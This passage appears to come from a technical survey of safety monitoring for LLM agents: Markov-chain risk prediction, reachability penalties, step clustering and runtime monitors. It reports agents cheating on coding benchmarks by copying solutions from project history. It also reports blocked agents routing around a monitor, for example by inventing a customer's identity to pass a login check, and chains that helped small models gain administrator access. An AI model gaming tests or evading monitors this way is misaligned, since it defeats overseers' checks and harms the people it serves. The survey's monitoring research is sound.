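For the log-deletion agent, the conditions might be "the old logs exist", "the recent logs exist", "a backup exists" and "the operator has approved deletion". If there is a backup and the operator has approved, both correct commands lead to (0, 1, 1, 1) despite their different wording, and the command with the wrong sign leads to (1, 0, 1, 1). A program can check the first three conditions on the server itself. It can store the fourth when the operator gives approval, so the record doesn't depend on whether a summary of the conversation includes it.

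### A stove left on

Wang and Wei (2025), in *ProbGuard*, use states of this kind to predict harm. Their example is a household robot that turns on the stove to cook dinner and then, while the water heats, gets a request to fetch a parcel from the porch. The safety rule is that the robot must not be out of the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Turning on the stove doesn't break the rule, and neither does leaving the kitchen. The method works as follows:

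1. Choose the conditions. Here they are "stove on", "robot in kitchen" and "time limit passed". Three conditions allow eight states, and the developer discards impossible ones.
2. Record runs of the agent and convert each step into a state.
3. Count the transitions. In the example, the robot turned on the stove in 31 of the 184 recorded steps that began in the kitchen with the stove off, which gives a probability of 16.85%.
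4. Smooth the counts, so that a transition isn't treated as impossible just because it never occurred in the log.
5. Calculate the probability of staying safe from each state.
6. While the agent runs, look up that probability at every step and intervene if it is below a threshold θ.

The smoothing in the fourth step adds α, which Wang and Wei set to 1, to every transition that the developer considers possible:

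$$\hat P(s_j\mid s_i)=\frac{n_{ij}+\alpha}{n_i+k_i\,\alpha},$$

where n_ij is the number of recorded transitions from state i to state j, n_i is the total from state i, and k_i is the number of possible transitions from state i. If k_i is 4, the probability of turning on the stove becomes 32/188, or 17.0%, and a possible transition that never occurred gets 1/188, or 0.5%. Impossible transitions, such as a crashed car reaching its destination, stay at zero.

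The result is a Markov chain, which has states and transition probabilities but no separate actions. The probability V of staying safe is 0 in an unsafe state and 1 once the task has ended safely. Everywhere else it is the average over the next state:

$$V(s)=\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s)\,V(s').$$

Suppose the stove is on. From the kitchen, the robot next either turns off the stove and finishes, with probability 0.7, or leaves the kitchen, with probability 0.3. From outside, it returns in time with probability 0.6. Then V(kitchen) = 0.7 + 0.3 × V(outside) and V(outside) = 0.6 × V(kitchen), which gives 0.85 in the kitchen and 0.51 outside. With θ = 0.9, the monitor intervenes as soon as the stove is on. With θ = 0.7, it intervenes when the robot leaves the kitchen, and with θ = 0.5, it doesn't intervene before the rule is broken.

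Here V describes what this particular agent tends to do, whereas the reachability filter in the disk example assumed that the agent would take the best available actions. The robot could always walk back and turn off the stove, but V is low if the robot usually forgets. A developer who changes the model or the prompt therefore has to record new runs.

### Results with a household agent

Wang and Wei tested the monitor on simulated household tasks with an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, and learned each chain from 30 runs. The monitor either halted the agent or re-prompted it with an added alert that gave the rule, the current state and the evidence for the prediction. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the first two, and give the share of unsafe runs that the monitor prevented and the share of completed runs lost by using it.

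| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Completed runs | Unsafe runs prevented | Completed runs lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% | – | – |
| Halt, θ = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% | 94% | 82% |
| Halt, θ = 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% | 87% | 66% |
| Halt, θ = 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% | 47% | 31% |
| Halt, θ = 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% | 28% | 18% |
| Re-prompt, θ = 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% | 65% | 20% |

Halting at the strictest threshold nearly eliminated unsafe runs, but mostly because it halted nearly every run. A monitor that stopped runs at random would have equal figures in the last two columns, and here they are close, at 94% and 82%. Re-prompting prevented more than twice as many unsafe runs as halting at θ = 0.3, while losing about as many completed runs. This couldn't have been predicted from the chain, which describes runs without alerts.

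A program can calculate V for every state in advance, so looking up the probability took only 5 to 28 milliseconds per decision with up to 16 states.

Wang and Wei also tested the monitor on Apollo, a self-driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules and contains no language model. On safe drives, the monitor raised no false alarms at θ = 0.3, but the false-alarm rate was 75% at 0.5 and 100% at 0.7. At θ = 0.3, it warned up to 15.84 seconds before a violation, though in three of the seven scenarios it warned less than a second before. The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, came at θ = 0.7, but it means little because the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe drive at that threshold.

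### How many runs the guarantee needs

The method comes with a guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated chance of staying safe is within ε of the true one. It requires the number of visits to each state i to satisfy

$$n_i\ge(1.1\,B)^2\,\frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{2|S|}{\delta}\,\Big[\tfrac14-\Big(\max_j\Big|\tfrac12-\frac{n_{ij}}{n_i}\Big|-\tfrac23\varepsilon\Big)^2\Big],$$

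where |S| is the number of states and B measures how much a small error in one transition probability can grow in the final prediction. With eight states, B = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires up to about 350 visits to every state. With B = 10, this rises to about 35,000. The requirement applies to rarely visited states as well, and in a safety problem these may be the ones that matter most.

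B is large when an agent stays in the same state for a long time. Suppose that at each step an agent finishes safely with probability 0.0009, fails with probability 0.0001, and otherwise stays in the same state. Its chance of eventually failing is 10%. If an engineer estimates the per-step failure probability as 0.0002 instead, the prediction becomes 18%, so an error of 0.0001 in the estimate changes the prediction by eight percentage points.

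For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, Wang and Wei calculate that the household tasks need between 530 and about 100,000 runs each, compared with the 30 they used. In the driving tests, B was between ten million and a hundred million, which makes the guarantee impractical. A weaker guarantee, for chains estimated without smoothing, needs 185 to 1,016 runs. Wang and Wei present their tests as evidence that the monitor is useful with little data, not as certified results. Even the full guarantee allows an error of ten percentage points, so when θ is 0.9 it can't reliably distinguish a state with a 95% chance of staying safe from one with an 85% chance.

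### Too many conditions or too few

Each additional condition doubles the number of possible states, so twenty conditions allow 2²⁰, or about a million. Most combinations may never occur, but 30 runs of 20 steps contain only 600 transitions, so many states that do occur will have only one or two visits. Smoothing then determines much of the prediction. If the agent has left a state once and ten transitions from it are possible, the one that occurred gets a probability of 2/11 and each of the others gets 1/11. If one of those others leads to an unsafe state, its predicted probability of 9% comes entirely from the smoothing.

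Using too few conditions merges states that have different chances of future harm, and the merged process may not be Markov. In the stove example, the condition "time limit passed" is false both for a robot that left the kitchen one minute ago and for one that left nine minutes ago. Both get the same probability of staying safe, although the second robot has almost no time left. Wang and Wei avoid this in their driving tests by adding a countdown to the state. But a rule that allows 100 steps to respond needs 103 countdown states, and each can combine with every state of the car.

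A developer can test whether the chain leaves out relevant history. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), which fits Markov chains to agents' logs, checks whether knowing the previous state as well as the current one improves predictions of the next. Its criterion penalizes every extra parameter, though, so with few runs a chain may pass because the log has too little data to detect the missing history.

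Wang and Wei acknowledge that their guarantee covers errors from limited sampling but not errors from a poor choice of conditions. It also can't cover a harm that nobody listed. If the robot leaves a tap running and water floods the floor, none of the three conditions changes, so the estimated probability of staying safe doesn't change either.

### Predicting data leaks from sixty states

Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SafetyDrift*, apply a similar method to a Claude Sonnet agent that does office and technical work. Each state records three things: the most sensitive data the agent has read, on a five-point scale from none to credentials; the most powerful kind of tool it has used, on a four-point scale from reading files to network access; and how far its actions can be undone, on a three-point scale. Twelve rules sort the resulting 60 states into five risk levels. For example, a state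 counts as a violation if the agent has read sensitive data, has used the network and has just done something irreversible.

They estimated a separate Markov chain over the five levels for each of four kinds of task. The monitor raises an alarm when the chance of a violation within a fixed number of steps is too high. The limit is necessary because every level in their chain can eventually lead to a violation, so an agent that ran forever would be certain to commit one. In 72 test runs, the monitor flagged 36 of the 38 runs with a violation (94.7%) and 4 of the 34 without one (11.8%). On average, its alarms came 3.7 steps before the violation. A language model that judged each step separately flagged 52.6% of the runs with a violation and 38.2% of those without one.

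However, the type of task alone predicts violations just as well. Over all 357 runs, violations occurred in all 100 communication tasks, 80 of the 100 data-handling tasks and only 6 of the 157 technical tasks. Flagging every communication and data-handling run at the start would catch 180 of 186 violations (96.8%) and wrongly flag 20 of 171 safe runs (11.7%). The results are therefore not evidence that the sixty states help. The 100% violation rate for communication tasks may also be too high. Dhodapkar and Pishori point out that the labels record that the agent sent an email after reading sensitive data, but not whether it first removed that data from the email.

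They also checked the Markov assumption. The current risk level predicted the next one correctly 75.3% of the time, compared with 81.6% for the last two levels and 83.6% for the last three. A statistical test rejected the assumption, but a monitor that used the last two levels had exactly the same detection and false-alarm rates as one that used only the current level, as one would expect if the monitor's performance depends mostly on the type of task.

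Another of their experiments shows why predictive accuracy is a poor guide to choosing conditions. Leaving out the field for sensitive data made predictions of the next state 7 percentage points more accurate. But without this field, the monitor can't distinguish an agent that runs code after reading public data from one that does so after reading passwords.

Methods that choose conditions automatically also have this problem. *TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) starts from variables that a developer chose to record, such as the number of files written, and learns which true-or-false questions about them best predict the agent's next tool. If an agent deletes files whether or not it has approval, approval doesn't help predict the tool, so the method can leave it out. In a test on an agent that reads and writes files, the learned states detected unusual runs but also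 produced many false alarms. Koohestani and colleagues attribute the false alarms to states that merge too many different situations. They plan to split such states automatically, but haven't built that part yet.

### When a condition is itself uncertain

A program can check whether a file exists, but whether a message contains confidential information is a matter of judgement, and a classifier typically gives only a probability. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) describes how turning each probability into true or false can hide a risk. Suppose an agent wants to send text based on two messages to an outside service, and a classifier gives them probabilities of 0.45 and 0.25 of being confidential. With a cutoff of 0.5, the monitor treats neither message as confidential and allows the action. But if the two judgements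 are independent, the chance that at least one message is confidential is 1 − 0.55 × 0.75, or about 0.59. In the worst case, where the messages are never both confidential, it is 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70.

Before each tool call, their monitor calculates the state that the call would produce, puts a worst-case upper bound on the probability that this state breaks a rule, and blocks the call if the bound is too high. Calculating the exact worst case becomes exponentially harder as the number of uncertain facts grows, so they use a faster approximation that never underestimates it. The approximation can block safe actions, but it doesn't allow any that the exact calculation would block.

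The probabilities have to come from tests. If a tool that removes confidential details makes no mistakes in 100 trials, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is still about 3%. If a run uses the tool 20 times and nothing is known about how its failures are related, the worst-case chance of at least one failure is about 59%. Long tasks could therefore exceed any reasonable limit on the chance of failure unless the developer tests the tools far more. Solko-Breslin and colleagues also assume that an attacker can't make the tools fail more often.

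### Checking an agent before it runs

A model checker is a program that determines whether a finite model of a system can break a formal rule. Some agents already have a finite model because their developers define the permitted steps as a graph. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) extracts this graph from four widely used agent frameworks and checks it before the agent runs.

One of their checks tests whether an agent can use a sensitive tool without human approval. It deletes every approval step from the graph and searches from the start. If the search still reaches the tool, there is a path that avoids approval, and the checker prints it. This is a reachability analysis in which the states are positions in the workflow. It covers every path, including those that testing never reached, and takes about a tenth of a second on a graph with 5,000 steps.

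Xavier and colleagues found that 5 of 18 workflows had structural defects such as dead ends, and 10 had no human approval step. They wrote the workflows themselves and included known defects, so these figures don't measure how common such problems are in practice.

The check is much less useful for an agent that works in a shell. If every command goes through the same tool, listing a directory and deleting payroll records are the same step in the graph. The developer then has to require approval for all commands or for none, unless something else inspects the command. *VIGIL* (2026) does this at runtime. It extracts facts from the run's tool calls, so a general rule such as "validate before use" becomes a check on the file the agent is about to use.

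Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies on specifying, checking and enforcing rules for agents. They found that checks before deployment are limited to workflows fixed in advance, and that existing verified systems handle plans of about 5 to 30 actions. They also consider writing the rules a bigger obstacle than checking them. On one benchmark, GPT-4o translated planning problems into a formal language with valid syntax 96.1% of the time but with the right meaning only 24.8% of the time. A model trained for the task got the meaning right 34.2% of the time. Newer models may do better, but people make such mistakes too. In *Agentproof*, a rule labelled "deploy approval" requires approval after each deployment and before the next, which lets an agent deploy first and get approval afterwards.

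Blocking forbidden actions may also achieve less than it seems to. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of customer-service agents in which a monitor stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely. When the monitor blocked one action, the agents tried others, such as inventing a customer's identity to pass a login check. This is a single study, and Dantas and colleagues give the lowest certainty rating to seven of the nine main claims they assess.

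### Tracking what can be undone

Some recent systems record whether the agent's effects on its environment are reversible. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates the text an agent has read and written, which a program can always cut back to an earlier point, from changes to the outside world. It classifies actions by their effects on the world. Some change nothing, some can be compensated for but not exactly reversed, and some can't reasonably be undone.

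The type of action doesn't always determine whether it can be reversed. A deletion is reversible only if there is a working backup, so a monitor has to check for one first.

The reversibility field also has to record whether any earlier action was irreversible. Dhodapkar and Pishori describe the field as covering all of the agent's actions so far, but their update rule replaces it with the reversibility of the latest action. If the agent listed a directory after an irreversible deletion, the field would return to "fully reversible". The other two fields keep their highest value so far, and the reversibility field should similarly keep its least reversible value.

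Other systems make more actions reversible. *Parallax* (2026) proposes saving a copy of whatever an agent is about to overwrite or delete. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's prompt and environment together, and keeps a record of earlier attempts so that the agent can avoid repeating a mistake. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) observes that correcting the text doesn't repair the environment, so restoring the prompt alone isn't enough.

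Restoring the files is not always enough either. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes 63 audited cases in which a program had discarded part of a run. In 25 of them, leftover data on the server running the model changed a protected decision, even though the discarded text was no longer in the prompt.

None of this can recall a sent email or a public post. *Parallax* therefore recommends human approval before irreversible actions that affect outside systems. Another option is to hold such actions in a queue and check them before they take effect, which *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* credits with reducing irreversible mistakes. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that undoing actions was the rarest capability among the systems it covered, and that undoing outside effects such as payments was rarer still.

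### How far this rescues relative reachability

Over full histories, relative reachability, the penalty for closing off states, can't tell listing a directory from erasing it. Hand-chosen conditions fix this problem.

The log-deletion agent's state can be described by three conditions: the old logs exist, the recent logs exist, and a backup of both exists. In this example, the agent can delete either set of logs and restore both from a backup, but can't create or remove backups. Listing the directory changes none of the conditions, so it has no penalty. Deleting the recent logs also has no penalty if there is a backup, since the agent can restore them. Without a backup, four of the eight states are reachable before the deletion and two afterwards, so the penalty is 2/8, or 0.25.

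Deleting the old logs without a backup also incurs a penalty of 0.25, even though the operator asked for the deletion, because the penalty measures lost options and not whether anyone wanted them. The method can still work, since only the requested deletion earns a reward, but the developer has to set the weight β low enough that this reward exceeds the weighted penalty.

The calculation also depends on what the agent could do, but the Markov chains in this section describe only what it usually does. If the agent never restores files in the recorded runs, its chain treats every deletion as permanent. Koohestani and colleagues instead build a Markov decision process with the tools as actions. A model checker can then find the highest probability of reaching a state over all choices of tool, which is the quantity relative reachability requires. But their model treats any transition missing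 from the log as impossible, so it leaves out a restore command that nobody has tried. A developer would have to add the command by hand or test it in a sandbox.

A more serious drawback is that hand-chosen conditions partly defeat the purpose of relative reachability, which was meant to penalise damage that nobody had thought to list. The developer no longer has to say which changes are bad, but still has to list everything that might change. An agent that destroys something outside the list receives no penalty.

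Using a complete image of the server as the state would remove the need for a list of conditions, but an exact image, like a full history, never recurs, so every action would again look irreversible. The developer would still have to decide which differences to ignore, which amounts to choosing conditions.

If the agent can restore the server from a saved copy, nearly everything it does to the local files has a penalty of zero. The remaining penalties are mostly for outside effects, such as emails and payments. Requiring approval before those actions gives much the same protection without calculating reachability.

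## Discovering states by clustering behaviour

A developer can record an agent's runs, have an algorithm group similar steps, and treat each group as a state, instead of choosing conditions by hand. The developer doesn't need a list of harms, but which differences between steps matter depends on the algorithm.

### Grouping steps by what the agent observes

The simplest rule gives two steps the same state if the agent saw the same thing before acting. Some developers already use this rule in training, for a different purpose. When an agent fails after 30 steps, the final reward doesn't show which steps were to blame. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, address this problem with a method called GiGPO. They run an agent eight times on a task from the same starting point, and group all steps at which it faced the same observation.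 They then score each action against the others in its group G:

$$A_i=R_i-\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{j\in G}R_j,$$

where R_i is the discounted reward that followed action i.

Suppose two runs reach the same page of search results in an online shop. In one run, the agent opens the wrong item, returns to the page and picks the right item, which earns a reward of 1. In the other, it opens the next page and never finds the item. With γ = 0.9, the discounted rewards are 0.81 for opening the wrong item, 1 for picking the right item and 0 for opening the next page. Subtracting their mean, 0.60, gives scores of 0.21, 0.40 and −0.60. GiGPO adds each of these to another score that reflects how well the whole run went.

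With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GiGPO completed about 86% of simulated household tasks, compared with 73% for a standard method that scores only whole runs. Fewer than 35% of the groups contained only one step, so observations recurred often, whereas full histories almost never recur. But these tasks describe rooms and objects in stock phrases. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that in complex environments, noise or small differences can make identical states hard to detect.

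*STAPO* (Qi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the rule for agents that read free text from a search engine, giving two observations the same state if their text-matching score is at least 0.9. Lowering this threshold to 0.5 increased the average group size from 2.21 to 3.15 steps, but average accuracy barely changed, from 43.0% to 42.9%. The extra merging may have been harmless, or the groups may matter little in tasks of at most four turns.

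Matching observations also ignores how the agent reached them. *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) points out that steps with the same current state can have different histories, which can bias the scores. It compares each step within several groups, whose members share different amounts of history, and combines the results. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) raises a similar concern about comparing decisions made after different amounts of progress.

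The problem is worse for safety. `find` prints nothing whichever logs it deletes, so a state based only on the latest observation would merge a server that has lost its old logs with one that has lost its recent logs.

### Clustering embedded steps

*TopoCurate* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes both the action and its result in the state. It embeds each separately and merges two steps if their actions have a cosine similarity of at least about 0.95 and their results at least about 0.90. A request to change a customer's order therefore leads to one state if the system accepts it and another if the system asks for confirmation.

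Such a rule doesn't by itself determine the states. Suppose the embeddings of three commands point at 0, 15 and 30 degrees. The cosine similarity is 0.97 for each neighbouring pair but 0.87 for the outer pair. The middle command matches the other two, but they don't match each other, so the algorithm needs another rule to decide whether all three share a state.

For customer-service tasks with 16 runs each, Yang and colleagues merged an average of 392 to 526 steps per task into 87 to 138 states. They then estimated the chance of success from each state and used the estimates to choose training data. These estimates are rough because the average state has only about four visits. If the true chance is 50%, four independent visits give a standard error of 25 percentage points. Common states, such as verifying a customer's identity, have more visits, while states at the ends of rare branches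 have fewer.

Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, build on this approach but use HDBSCAN, which finds dense groups of points separated by sparser regions. HDBSCAN does not need a preset number of clusters, and it leaves isolated points unassigned. They require at least five steps per cluster and put all unassigned steps into a single outlier state.

The following example applies the method to five runs of the log-deletion agent, with a minimum cluster size of three. Each run lists the old logs, deletes some logs and then checks the free space. Two of the runs include an extra step.

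| Run | What differs | Sequence of states |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deletes with `-delete` | List, Delete, Check |
| 2 | Deletes with `-exec rm {} +` | List, Delete, Check |
| 3 | Reads the server's clock before deleting | List, Outlier, Delete, Check |
| 4 | Types the minus sign and deletes the recent logs | List, Delete, Check |
| 5 | Switches off the nightly backup before deleting | List, Outlier, Delete, Check |

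List, Delete and Check each account for 5 of the 17 steps (29.4%), and the outlier state accounts for 2 (11.8%). We would give later steps less weight if we wanted to estimate the occupancy measure instead. Counting transitions also shows that the agent goes directly from List to Delete in three of the five runs.

The clusters correctly ignore the difference between the two endings of the command, but they probably also ignore the minus sign in run 4, because text embeddings can place commands that differ by one character very close together. Run 5 has the same sequence as run 3, although switching off the backup is dangerous, unlike reading the clock. No method that uses only these states can distinguish the harmful runs from the harmless ones.

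### How well the clusters predict success

Gill and colleagues tested whether such states could be used to predict how a run would end. They used three benchmarks: τ²-bench, where agents serve airline, retail and telecom customers; BFCLv3, where agents call functions over several turns; and AgentClinic, where an agent interviews a simulated patient, orders tests and gives a diagnosis. They recorded 50 runs per task with each of three models.

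A text encoder turned each action and each observation into 3,072 numbers. One group of classifiers used the average of these numbers over a run, which discards the order of the steps. Another group used the run's sequence of clusters, counting either single clusters or sequences of up to two or up to five clusters. For each task, the classifiers trained on about 33 runs and predicted success in the rest. The table gives the AUROC for telling successful runs from failed ones.

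| Benchmark and model | Averaged embeddings, best classifier | Clusters, visit frequencies only | Clusters, best classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.928 | 0.860 | 0.868 |
| τ²-bench, Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.911 | 0.917 | 0.917 |
| τ²-bench, GPT-5-mini | 0.891 | 0.919 | 0.919 |
| BFCLv3, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.830 | 0.857 | 0.857 |
| BFCLv3, Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.926 | 0.908 | 0.915 |
| BFCLv3, GPT-5-mini | 0.927 | 0.913 | 0.948 |
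| AgentClinic, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.773 | 0.688 | 0.688 |
| AgentClinic, Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.849 | 0.792 | 0.792 |
| AgentClinic, GPT-5-mini | 0.772 | 0.768 | 0.768 |

The better of the two approaches reached between 0.77 and 0.95 in every row, so a run's actions and observations are good predictors of its outcome. But clustering beat averaged embeddings in only four of the nine rows, even though it had a slight advantage because Gill and colleagues clustered all 50 runs together, which let the test runs help define the states. A live monitor would have to fit each new run into states defined without it.

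The third column is the most relevant to occupancy methods because its classifiers use only how often a run visited each state. They did nearly as well as the classifiers that also used the order of states, except with GPT-5-mini on BFCLv3. How often a run visits each cluster therefore carries information about its outcome.

One cause of AgentClinic's lower scores is that the steps before the final diagnosis don't always settle whether it will be right, and no choice of states can change that. Gill and colleagues had the three models repeat the final diagnosis ten times from the same interview, and between 17% and 34% of interviews led to a real mixture of right and wrong answers.

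They also trained a neural network, Precog-RM, that reads the embedded steps directly and compares a new run with a few labelled runs of the same task. It had the best score in seven of the nine rows. Another version makes predictions during a run. On τ²-bench, it stopped 45% of runs early when it had to be at least 90% confident, and it predicted 84% of those correctly. On BFCLv3, it stopped 37% early and predicted 90% of those correctly.

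### Naming steps with a language model

A language model can name the steps instead. Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, do this in three stages:

1. The model reads the recorded runs and proposes categories for actions and their results.
2. It merges categories that mean the same thing.
3. It goes through each run again and labels every step with a category for the action and another for the result.

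An older algorithm, Alergia, then turns the labelled runs into a Markov chain. It starts with a tree in which runs share a branch until their labels first differ. It then merges nodes that have the same label if the runs continue in similar ways from both. Suppose a particular label comes next in f₁ of n₁ visits to one node, and in f₂ of n₂ visits to the other. In the standard test, the nodes can merge if, for every possible next label,

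$$\Big|\frac{f_1}{n_1}-\frac{f_2}{n_2}\Big|<\sqrt{\tfrac12\ln\tfrac{2}{\alpha}}\,\Big(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_1}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_2}}\Big),$$

and the nodes that follow also pass. The constant α sets how strict the test is. If the agent behaves differently after two steps with the same label, the chain can keep them as separate states. Clustering individual steps can't do this, because it looks at each step without what came before or after.

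But the test needs a lot of data. With α = 0.05 and ten visits to each node, the right-hand side is 0.86, so the algorithm would merge a node after which the agent always asks for approval with one after which it asks only 20% of the time. To separate nodes whose frequencies differ by 0.2, it needs about 185 visits to each. With too little data, the algorithm merges too much, which is the more dangerous mistake for a safety method.

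Lopez-Miguel and colleagues recorded an agent trying to gain administrator access to 12 deliberately vulnerable Linux machines, with 20 runs per machine and at most 20 turns per run. They learned a separate chain for each machine. One machine let an ordinary user run any command as administrator. After the agent discovered this, it took control immediately in 30% of cases and kept exploring first in the rest. Even if all 20 runs passed through that state once, the standard error of the 30% figure would be about ten percentage points.

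The chains can be simplified to explain what the agent did. For one machine, keeping only the shortest paths to success reduced 57 states to seven and showed that the crucial step was reading the command history. For another, merging states that lead back to one another reduced 41 states to seven, but partly hid a file important to the attack.

The chains also helped smaller models carry out the attacks. At each turn, a program located the current state in the chain and suggested the next command. With this help, a 14-billion-parameter model succeeded in 38.3% of 60 runs, up from 1.7%, and an 8-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 5.0% to 28.3%. Each small model labelled its own steps, so a monitor could plausibly track the state with little compute. The gains don't isolate the effect of the states, because the program also supplied working commands and discouraged repetition.

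Lopez-Miguel and colleagues don't report how well the chains predict runs that weren't used to learn them. With at most 400 steps per machine, a chain of 57 states averages at most about seven visits per state, so its probabilities could be far off. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* tests how well a chain fits the runs and resamples whole runs to get uncertainty intervals, and both checks would help here.

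### From task success to harm

These results measure task success, not harm. In the five-run example, run 5 counts as a success because it deletes the right logs, even though it also switches off the backup.

Gill and colleagues' choice of tasks also excludes rare outcomes. They ran τ²-bench and BFCLv3 tasks ten times each and dropped those that always succeeded or always failed, which left 200 of 278 tasks on τ²-bench and 200 of 400 on BFCLv3. They also required each test task to have at least five successes and five failures among its 50 runs. This makes sense for studying success, but it means every outcome the classifiers had to predict occurred in at least 10% of a task's runs.

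Serious harm should be much rarer. If an agent does something harmful in 1% of runs, there is a 61% chance that 50 runs contain no example. If the harm takes one step, the chance that those runs contain the five examples needed for a separate cluster is about 1 in 7,000. Any harmful step will instead join a familiar cluster that it resembles or fall into the outlier state.

Harmful steps can go undetected in the outlier state, because all steps there count as the same. Suppose the reference policy spends 4% of its steps in the outlier state, all of them unusual but harmless. A new policy also spends 4% of its steps there, but half of those steps disable backups. The occupancy ratio for that state is 1, so an occupancy penalty doesn't discourage the harmful steps.

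People may also discard rare behaviour as noise. *Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026) describes an agent that decides who may access a system. A clustering algorithm sorted 98 of its answers into groups of 58 and 37, and left three on their own. The paper treated those three as negligible, but in access control one wrong decision could matter more than the other 97.

Clustering each task separately is another obstacle. "Cluster 7" in one task is unrelated to "cluster 7" in the next, and a new task has no clusters until someone has recorded enough runs of it. An operator can't run an unfamiliar deletion job 50 times on a live server to find out what its states are.

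ATLAS comes closer to measuring harm, because most operators would put gaining administrator access in the failure set. A model checker could use the chain to calculate how likely the agent is to gain that access. But the agent's task was to break into machines with known weaknesses, so the runs contained many break-ins. They don't show whether the method would find a break-in that happens once in a thousand ordinary jobs.

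Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Hodoscope*, where they looked for agents cheating on programming benchmarks. A language model summarises each action without its task-specific details. Their program embeds the summaries, places them on a two-dimensional map and estimates the density of each group of runs on it. It then shows a person the actions that are more common in one group than in the others. The groups can be different models on one benchmark, or one model on different tasks.

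The method found a previously unknown flaw in Commit0, a benchmark where agents have to rewrite deleted code. The old code was still in the project's history, and some agents copied it. After the maintainers removed the history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%.

Zhong and colleagues also measured how many actions a person would have to read before reaching the first confirmed case of cheating. The table gives averages over ten repeats on Commit0, on a set of tasks that agents can pass only by cheating, and on a version of SWE-bench that exposed the solutions.

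| How the program chooses actions | Commit0 | Impossible tasks | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density differences between groups | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| The same, without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| The same, with weaker language and embedding models | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| HDBSCAN clusters compared between groups | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| At random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

HDBSCAN helped on the first two benchmarks but did worse than random choice on the third, where its results varied widely. Density differences did much better on all three. But they work only if one group misbehaves more than the others, and Zhong and colleagues tested them on groups known to contain cheating. In the SWE-bench runs, the relevant commands made up 2% of the group's actions, making them far more common than the harm that a safety method should prevent.

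### Sensitivity to settings, labels and new agents

Studies differ on how much a clustering method's settings affect its results. *ProbeLLM* (2026), which clusters questions that language models get wrong, reports that its clusters were highly stable across a wide range of settings. *FailureScope* (2026) clusters 1,253 benchmark tasks by which models fail them and by the tasks' text, and finds that the quality of the clusters depended on how it combined the two. It had to split one cluster of 278 tasks in a second stage. Both papers cluster failed questions or tasks rather than an agent's steps.

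When clustering steps, the choice of what to embed can matter more than the choice of algorithm. On τ²-bench with DeepSeek-V3.2, Gill and colleagues' best cluster classifier scored 0.866 with actions and observations together and 0.955 with observations alone. On AgentClinic with GPT-5-mini, dropping the actions lowered the score from 0.769 to 0.708. Adding the model's written reasoning lowered the score for clusters from 0.916 to 0.852 in the one setting they tried, but hardly affected the score for averaged embeddings. A developer who can't test against known harms has no obvious way to choose what to embed.

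Changing the embedding model seems to matter less. When Yang and colleagues replaced theirs, the new grouping of steps had 87.8% agreement with the old one. Rare steps could still have been grouped differently, since common steps account for most of that figure.

The evidence on the labelling model is mixed. Zhong and colleagues' results barely changed when they used weaker models for both the summaries and the embeddings. But when they showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent using a project's history to find the solution, it called the action "a routine investigation step" until they told it about the problem. A model that names steps could likewise label cheating as ordinary research. ATLAS's second stage adds to the risk because a model might merge labels as similar as "delete old logs" and "delete recent logs". Lopez-Miguel and colleagues don't report how using a different labelling model affects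 their chains.

States also change when the agent changes. As GiGPO trained its agent, the share of groups with at least 50 steps fell from 5.6% to 3.1%, because the agent stopped repeating useless actions. By the end of training, most groups had six to eight steps, about one for each of the eight runs. A density estimated from the early runs would no longer describe the trained agent.

Precog-RM, a network that doesn't use clusters, gives indirect evidence of how well clusters would carry over to new models and tasks. When trained on runs from one model, it scored an average of 0.795 on runs from a different model, compared with about 0.86 when its training had included that model. Training on runs from two other models raised the average to 0.835. It didn't carry over to new kinds of task. After training on BFCLv3, it scored 0.763 on τ²-bench, below the 0.829 scored by the same network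 with random weights.

Reusing old clusters for a new agent can mislabel new behaviour. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a system for analysing millions of agent steps. In its simplest form, the system assigns each new step to the nearest existing cluster, so even a new kind of harm gets an existing label. Dar warns that clustering settings are hard to choose and that old categories can distort new data as behaviour drifts.

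An outlier state is better in this respect, provided the program assigns to it the steps that are far from every old cluster. If the outlier share rises from 2% under the reference policy to 6% under a new one, the occupancy ratio is 3, which can trigger a penalty or an alarm. The developer still has to read those steps to find out whether the agent has started doing something harmful, such as disabling backups, or something harmless, such as reading the clock.

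## Predicting unsafe text from a model's internal states

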